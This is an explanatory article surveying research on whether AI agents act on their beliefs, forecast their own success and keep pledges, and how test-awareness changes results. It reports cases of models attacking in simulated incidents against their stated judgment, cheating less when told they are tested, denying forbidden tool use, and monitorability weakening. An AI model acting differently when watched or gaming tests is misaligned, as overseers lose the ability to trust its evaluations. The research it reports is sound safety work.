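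A model can also score well on a measure such as correlation while predicting the wrong rates. Suppose it forecasts that it will break a rule 1%, 2% and 4% of the time in three situations, and the real rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. The correlation is perfect, but the model breaks the rule five times as often as it predicted.

Even when tests confirm a model's denial that it would act harmfully, they don't rule out harmful action. GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 480 trials of the staged blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios. If the trials were independent, the real rate in scenarios like these could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, and the trials set no limit on the rate in other kinds of scenarios.

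## Do AI agents act on what they believe and succeed as often as they expect?

Language-model agents sometimes choose actions that conflict with their apparent beliefs, and in one test on software tasks they succeeded less than half as often as they expected. Either failure can make a guarantee about an agent's beliefs useless. A robot that believes there is a wall ahead is safe only if it acts on that belief. An operator who delegates work because an agent expects to succeed 77% of the time needs that figure to be roughly right.

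Engineers can verify the link between belief and choice in a belief–desire–intention agent by checking its program. With a language model, researchers have to estimate its beliefs and values, then check whether its choices fit both.

### Measuring the gap between belief and choice

Okcu and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in their text maze with a key and a locked door. The maze has 39 open cells. At each step the model receives the whole map and is told whether it holds the key, so it needs no memory. It reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down.

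The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. One probe predicts the agent's position, another whether it has the key, and a third whether the door is open. Together they give a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the maze.

The researchers inferred the values from the model's choices, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the model is more likely to make a move if it places a higher value on the state that follows, and they looked for the values that best fitted its moves.

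They then calculated the expected regret of each move, which is how much value the model loses on average, according to its beliefs, compared with an agent that knows the true state. Expected regret is the sum of two parts:

- The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best action given the agent's beliefs, minus that of the action it took.
- The value of missing information is the expected value of learning the true state before choosing, minus that of the best action given the agent's beliefs.

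Suppose a warehouse robot believes there is a 70% chance that the left aisle is free and a 30% chance that the right one is. Entering the free aisle is worth 10, entering the other is worth 0, and waiting is worth 4. The robot waits. If it knew which aisle was free, it would get 10, so its expected regret is 6. The best action given its beliefs is to go left, which has an expected value of 7, so its belief–action gap is 7 − 4 = 3. The other 3 of its regret comes from not knowing which aisle is free.

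### How reasoning changed the gap

Okcu and colleagues compared the model's moves after reasoning with its moves when they forced it to answer immediately. The averages cover 3,194 decisions.

| Quantity | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by more than 40%. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's choices more consistent with its beliefs, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. The position probe found the exact cell in 34.8% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

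The loss of precision may explain part of the improvement. If the warehouse robot became less certain and gave each aisle a 50% chance, going left would be worth only 5. The robot's gap would fall from 3 to 1 even if it still waited, while the value of missing information would rise from 3 to 5. In the maze, the gap fell by 0.199, and the value of missing information rose by about half that amount. In states outside the probes' training data, the gap fell by 0.117, but expected regret fell by only 0.030.

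### Correct reports and wrong moves

The model correctly reported a wall and still walked into it in three of 13 decisions, which the researchers had assembled mainly to study failures. A larger set of measurements better shows how loosely the model's reports and choices are connected. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning, recorded which move it preferred, and asked it six questions: whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open.

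The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 161 cases the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of them all six answers stayed correct. The six answers don't determine which route is shortest, so the model could have known all six facts and still have been mistaken about where a corridor led, though the wall cases are harder to explain this way.

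Similar conflicts occur in more serious settings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a frontier model frequently attacked in simulated replications of a security incident, even when its answer to a direct question was that attacking would harm real people.

### What probes and inferred values can't establish

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it when it chooses. To test this, Okcu and colleagues used a probe to predict how decided a model was from its activations over the last few words of its reasoning. They then edited those activations to push the model towards a particular move. This worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activations over those words with those from another decision produced the other decision's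 move in 20.8% of cases.

Adding one sentence to the text asserting that the model's second choice was correct had a much larger effect. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if it had given that move at least 95%. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed edits don't prove the model doesn't use the information, since other edits might work.

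The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves from unfamiliar states after reasoning, and 29.2% without reasoning. Guessing at random among the four moves would get 25%. A large gap between the inferred values and the model's moves could therefore mean that the researchers had the values wrong, rather than that the model acted against them.

The method could also make the opposite error, because it infers a model's values from the same kind of behaviour that those values are used to judge. If a fault in how a model chooses consistently turned it away from the goal, the method could infer that the model dislikes the goal and report a small gap. The study gives reasonable evidence that a model can have relevant information and fail to act on it, but 0.268 does not directly measure how much value the model knowingly gives up.

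### Expected and actual success

An agent whose choices fit its beliefs can still be wrong about whether its work will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Three models attempted the tasks. A second agent running the same model then estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. It could read the code but not run it.

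The researchers asked for estimates before the attempt, at three points during it, and after the agent had proposed a solution.

| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the attempt | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

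Suppose a company gains 1 from each solution that works and loses 1 from each that doesn't. If it accepted all of Gemini's solutions, it would expect to gain 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 per task but would actually lose 0.56. Accepting only the solutions that an agent rates highly would not help much, because after an ordinary review, agents gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct.

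The tests date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. A higher success rate would narrow the gap between expected and actual success even if the agents' estimates were no better informed. It therefore matters whether the agents could at least tell their successes from their failures.

The agents mostly couldn't tell successful solutions from failed ones. After the attempt, they gave a successful solution a higher estimate than a failed one 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, when guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the attempt did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although the agents had less information. The difference is within the margin of error for each model, but it goes the same way in all three. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent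 estimated a 45% chance of success because the name of a setting was hard to find out. It raised this to 82% after seeing a neat solution, which then failed.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's average estimate ended up below its success rate, so an operator who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

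### Asking for faults instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating a change's chance of success. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line change an 85% chance, but the change failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had traced the code further, found that a later step would drop the new data, and given the change a 25% chance.

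On average, this instruction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions. A standard statistical correction, which needs only a record of past estimates and outcomes, reduced GPT's error to 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad solutions than for good ones, which would help to identify the bad ones, but with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

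Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure before the attempt, but only 13% of those predictions were right.

Estimates were too high for every combination of reviewer and author, so the models were not simply favouring their own work. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than other models' solutions, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

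### Training confidence on final outcomes

A more direct remedy is to reward an agent for accurate forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, to state with each action how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of the reward is

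1 − (c − Y)².

This reward encourages honesty because an agent earns the most on average when it states its real chance of success. If that chance is 20%, an agent that says 20% earns 0.84 on average, and one that says 80% earns 0.48. Every step in an attempt is scored against the same final outcome, Y, so the agent learns to predict whether the attempt will succeed, not whether its next step is sensible.

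In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this reduction came from learning to expect failure. Average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts took more steps. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have almost no calibration error, even though its confidence would not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

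The training did make the agent's confidence somewhat more informative. Among the first three steps of each attempt, the tenth where the agent was most confident came from successful attempts 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. The trained agent could also recognise harder tasks from the first step, whereas the untrained agent's most likely answer at that step was always 50% in a check of 64 tasks.

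But the agent didn't become better at the tasks, and it didn't detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person, but not when to interrupt an attempt that is going wrong. Results were better in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where success rose from 15% to 26% and the agent learned to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task within the first few steps. Hathidara trained each version in ALFWorld only once, so the differences between versions may not be reliable.

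### Pledges and compliance

Operators may care more about whether an agent follows the rules during a task than about whether it finishes the task. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open models kept their commitments in scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In each run, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a case with several options, and then challenged its choice. A separate model rated the strength of the agent's commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether its final choice followed the rules.

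Every pledge in the 5,760 runs scored at least 4, meaning a strong commitment. With the same written persona and memories of past decisions, GLM-5.3-Flash kept its pledge in 93.8% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and Gemma4-31B in 97.1%.

Those compliance rates are fairly high, and the scenarios contain many more conflicts than ordinary office work. However, a reader can't tell from the pledges which agent is more reliable. Without the persona and memories, Gemma's compliance fell to 91.2%, but it still pledged just as firmly in every run. The denials of forbidden tool use that Blandfort and Pawar collected also stayed the same when behaviour changed. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question, such as what the policy requires in a particular case, might produce more varied answers, but they didn't test one.

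The study mainly examined what happens when an operator replaces the model behind an agent but keeps its instructions. Replacing GLM with Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, which was more than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek made no clear difference. An agent with the same name, memories and pledges may therefore behave differently after an upgrade, so its earlier record isn't a fully reliable guide to its later behaviour.

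### Predicting new behaviour from old

If an agent's forecasts and pledges are unreliable, an observer could rely on its behaviour instead. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on how well this can work under favourable assumptions. The agent is assumed to always take the action that its internal world model rates best. It is also assumed to be "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where people observe it. The observer knows those effects and what the agent is trying to maximise, but can't see its world model.

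They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A would help 20 of those 40, and B would help all 40. Each treatment would help 20 of the other 60.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose? Nothing changes for the first 40 patients, so B still leads by 20 among them. But nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy.

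- The AI might believe that B would now help all 60 and A none of them. B would then help 100 patients and A 20.
- It might believe that A would help all 60 and B none. A would then help 80 patients and B 40.

Both beliefs fit everything anyone has observed, so the observer can't rule out either choice, even with perfect knowledge of the AI's past behaviour. This is true even though all the AI's beliefs about the original setting are correct.

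More familiar circumstances make prediction possible. Let s be the share of past patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and let a and b be the shares of those patients whom A and B helped. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out A exactly when

s × b > s × a + (1 − s).

The right side counts every patient whose response is unknown as a success for A. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the AI might still choose A. If 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.55, and the AI would certainly choose B. With these success rates, the AI is certain to choose B only if more than two thirds of patients have healthy blood pressure.

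Observing the agent in several settings can narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, without learning how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. This would happen if the medical AI were told only that its new hospital's patients differ in blood pressure. Data on the new patients can make some decisions predictable again.

### When the assumptions are only roughly true

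Real agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues also study weaker versions. In the medical example, under the original assumptions, the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.40 (40 patients in 100). If its beliefs about the original setting may be slightly wrong, the lower limit falls to −0.55 for the size of error they consider. If the AI pursues a substitute for health that agrees with real health in at least 90% of the cases where patients do well, the lower limit is −0.64. If nobody knows how its goal relates to health, its past behaviour can't be used to predict its choice.

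They also allow for an agent that doesn't reliably notice small differences in value. The observer can then rule out an action only if another is better by a clear margin. This helps with minor lapses, but not with an agent that sees a wall and walks into it, since the difference in value there is obvious.

An agent's behaviour also reveals only part of what it believes about the harm it causes. Suppose the usual treatment helps 70% of patients and a new one helps 80%. With these success rates, the new treatment might help everyone the old one would have helped, or it might fail some patients who would have recovered on the old one, up to 20% of all patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can narrow down what the agent believes about this kind of harm, but can never show that the agent considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have fared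 equally well.

These are limits on certainty, and an observer who thinks some world models are more plausible than others can still make a good guess about what the agent will do. But that guess depends on the observer's prior, and if the prior is wrong, the agent's behaviour may not reveal the error until circumstances change.

### Suspicion of being tested

A safety test is useful only if the agent behaves similarly in ordinary use, and the agent may be able to tell when it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often state that they are in a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

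*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 and found internal activity linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for the slightly older Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the choices, so readers can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in use.

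*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which the author calls tentative, on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. The author gave Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task measured agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 responds the same way when it works out for itself that a task is a test, its test results will make it look more honest than it is.

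Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction when they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In these situations, an agent had to respond properly to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the difference was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

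Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling them its correct purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in the opposite direction. This may also help explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned both a test and what it measured.

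A tester therefore can't treat results from a model that suspects it is being tested as either a best case or a worst case. Correcting those results requires data from real use, and OpenAI has begun to track how models' behaviour there differs from their behaviour in tests. Developers can also have other models monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning while it works. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their evidence comes from pre-release tests of models by the UK government's AI Security Institute.
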